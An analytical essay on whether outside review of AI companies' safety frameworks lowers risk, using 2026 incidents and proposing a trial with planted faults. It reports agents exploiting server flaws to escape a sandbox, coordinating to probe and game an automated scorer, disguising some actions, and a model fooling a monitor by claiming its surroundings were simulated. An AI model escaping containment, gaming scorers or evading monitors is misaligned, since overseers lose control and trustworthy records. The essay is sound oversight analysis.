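OpenAI's figure of 11 adopted recommendations out of 22 is hard to interpret because recommendations differ in importance. Suppose reviewers make ten recommendations, nine to clarify the wording and one to give the night-shift security team the power to stop a dangerous test. If the company adopts only the first nine, it can truthfully report that it adopted 90%, though it rejected the only one that would have made much difference during an emergency.

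A company could weight the recommendations by importance. The reviewers should choose the weights before they hear the company's answer, because the company may see a recommendation as less important after rejecting it.

Research on journals suggests that peer review usually leads to small changes. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites an earlier study in which reviewers missed more omissions than they detected and, on average, asked for few changes. Authors thought most of those changes improved the paper, for example by toning down a conclusion to fit the results. Toning down a conclusion in a risk report lowers the risk only if it leads somebody to make a different decision.

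A company that changes its framework after an outside review might have made some of those changes anyway. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared in November and covered a report from August. METR thought it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

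On the day METR published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company was preparing its own analysis of its progress, including where it stood against its policy (his post is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Anthropic was therefore already working on the question, and outsiders can't tell whether METR influenced the answer or its date.

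Companies' own statements rarely settle whether outside review improved their frameworks. For example, Anthropic said that its 2025 sabotage reviews had "supported changes" to its practices. It made a stronger claim about tests by the US and UK governments' AI institutes, saying they had "materially improved the security of our systems", but this is the company's own judgement of how much the tests helped.

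To help show which changes came from the review, the company could list every change it already plans to make and give a sealed copy to an outsider before the reviewers report. Any later change on the list didn't originate with the review. Other changes might still have happened without the review, but the case for crediting the reviewers would be much stronger than it is now.

### Had anyone outside checked the safeguards that failed?

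The 2026 incidents are a test of outside review only if a reviewer had examined the safeguards that failed. METR had reviewed work by both OpenAI and Anthropic, but that alone doesn't show that it had examined those safeguards.

At OpenAI, the sandbox allowed agents to reach an internal server from which they could install software. Agents found previously unknown security flaws in that server and used them to get onto the internet. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. Its software for monitoring a model's written reasoning wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers to examine the incident afterwards, but in its summary it mentions no outside review of the sandbox before the incident.

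Anthropic had been relying largely on a single safeguard, the configuration that should have kept the test environment off the internet. It usually checked only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests were over. Anthropic says that its big security effort in the spring "missed" evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". An outside firm had built the test environments, but Anthropic's accounts of the incidents do not mention any outside reviewer checking whether they were sealed.

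The incident reports don't indicate that earlier outside reviews covered the failed safeguards, although some may have. The incidents therefore can't show either that outside review failed or that it would have prevented them.

The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". If the warning came from outsiders, it would support the second premise and count against the third. If it came from staff, it would be another case of insiders noticing a danger.

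The January incident does show that a lack of known incidents is less reassuring when no one has searched thoroughly for them. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's March review of that model's risk report had relied partly on weeks of public use without major incidents. METR was right about public use, since the January break-in happened during a test. But neither Anthropic nor METR knew at the time that a model from the same line had already broken into other organisations' systems.

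### What METR and Redwood added afterwards

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the broader data greatly strengthened their report.

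Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's own summary puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their efforts to understand the scorer. The difference matters because a company that only hid the answers better would not remove the agents' motive to study the scorer.

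The two accounts also differ on whether agents tampered with their records, which readers wouldn't know without the outside report. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Perhaps the two groups were counting different things.

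The investigation was narrow. OpenAI set the questions and dates, and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on its own infrastructure, how it had conducted its own investigation, and its plans for preventing a repeat. To analyse over a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. They produced good evidence about what happened in July, but they did not test the fourth premise because OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope.

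METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic promised wide-ranging access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is separate from the investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

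### Do the fixes lower the risk?

Both companies made changes quickly. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Anthropic has asked outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that each task can be solved. The second check is useful because agents given impossible tasks tend to look for workarounds. At OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

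These changes followed accidents, so they are weak evidence for peer review even if they work. The companies have tried to measure whether the changes work. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its detection of this kind of behaviour using what it knew in hindsight, so the result is weaker evidence about how the monitoring would handle a different attack.

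In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. That is real progress if it carries over outside the simulation, which Anthropic does not assume. Anthropic's new real-time blocking caught the behaviour reliably. But one of its new monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the worst incident, which involved Mythos 5, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. A reviewer who recommended such a monitor could still count the recommendation as adopted.

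To confirm the fourth premise, someone would have to run the same tests before and after a reviewer's suggested change, using attacks that the fix's designers hadn't seen. It would also help to know what caused the behaviour, but Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning it saw in Mythos 5. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In more thorough studies, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

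A review can add risk. Reviewers often ask for harder tests of what a model can do, and companies run many of these tests with safeguards off. If nobody also checks that the tests are contained, following that advice could make an accident more likely. Reviewers also hold confidential information, which makes them targets for theft. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

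### Credibility without safety

A sceptic might say that a friendly review is worse than none because it reassures customers and politicians without reducing the danger. The company could choose a reviewer it gets on with, limit the questions, remove what it doesn't want published, and then announce that independent experts have examined its work. It could then take a risk that customers and politicians would otherwise have resisted.

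Parts of this description fit real cases. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. When Anthropic gave a METR team employee-level access in October, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", though he still preferred having them there.

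The best reply is that a reviewer who publishes disagreements is much harder to use in this way. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but said in the same sentence that the models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic quoted only the first half, any journalist could quote the second. Rolls-Royce claimed that its reviewers had seen "nothing as advanced", but outsiders can't look up whether those reviewers also had criticisms.

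This reply works only to the extent that the reviewer can publish its reasons. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. That is a serious reason, and METR was able to publish a table describing the kinds of evidence that were missing.

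Anthropic also had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. It is encouraging that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But in its reviews of sabotage and automated research, METR has so far agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. METR may have been right each time, but a review that finds high risk would be a harder test of a company's willingness to publish criticism.

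### A trial with planted faults

Researchers could test the second premise for frameworks as Schroter and colleagues tested it for journals. They would write a realistic framework for an invented company, with some supporting records, and plant 12 serious faults in it. They would include three of each of the following kinds so that no profession has an advantage.

| Reviewers most likely to notice | Example of a planted fault |
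|---|---|
| Academic researchers | The company counts failures on impossible tasks as evidence that a model is weak |
| Engineers from technology firms | Staff must investigate alarms, but nobody on duty may stop a test |
| Pharma validation specialists | An approval stays valid after the company gives the model a new tool |
| Safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power | Two "independent" monitors run on the same server |

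The trial needs 160 reviewers, 40 from each of four professions. Half of each profession would go at random to mixed panels with one member from each profession, and half to panels of four from the same profession. That gives 20 mixed panels and 20 single-profession panels, five for each profession. Reviewers would first read the material alone and list their objections, then meet as a panel and agree on a joint list. Comparing the individual and joint lists would show whether mixed panels do better because their members know different things or because they learn from each other.

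If panels find six of the 12 faults on average, with a standard deviation of two, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.8 faults. If each reviewer worked one eight-hour day, the trial would take 1,280 hours of reviewers' time, compared with about 2,000 hours for AstraZeneca's audit.

Judges would score each list without knowing which kind of panel wrote it. They would also have to count wrong objections, or a panel could win by objecting to every paragraph. The researchers should decide in advance how important each fault is, and they should base the faults on real incidents, because engineers who invent faults will tend to invent ones that engineers notice. Reviewers should know that the company is fictional and that somebody may have altered the documents. This might make them more suspicious than usual, but it would affect both kinds of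 panel.

There is plenty of precedent for testing peer review in trials. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers 22 randomised trials on reviewing for medical journals, only seven of which had appeared since 2004. Two of the 22 tested the effect of adding a statistical reviewer, which is a small version of the mixed panel. Panel membership also seems better to test than training, because training and mentoring schemes for reviewers have shown little effect, according to *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*.

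A company could add a small test of the third premise. It would send its staff every urgent objection immediately, then divide the rest at random, sending half at once and the other half after two months. If staff fix nearly as many problems from the delayed half before seeing those objections as they fix from the first half in the same period, the company is crediting the review with work staff would have done anyway.

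Researchers can only plant faults that somebody has already thought of. The trial could therefore measure how well panels find known kinds of mistakes, but it would give much less evidence about whether they would recognise a danger that nobody has described. The judges could at least keep a separate list of sound objections that didn't concern the planted faults. If mixed panels produced more of those, a company would have a good reason to invite people from outside its own field.
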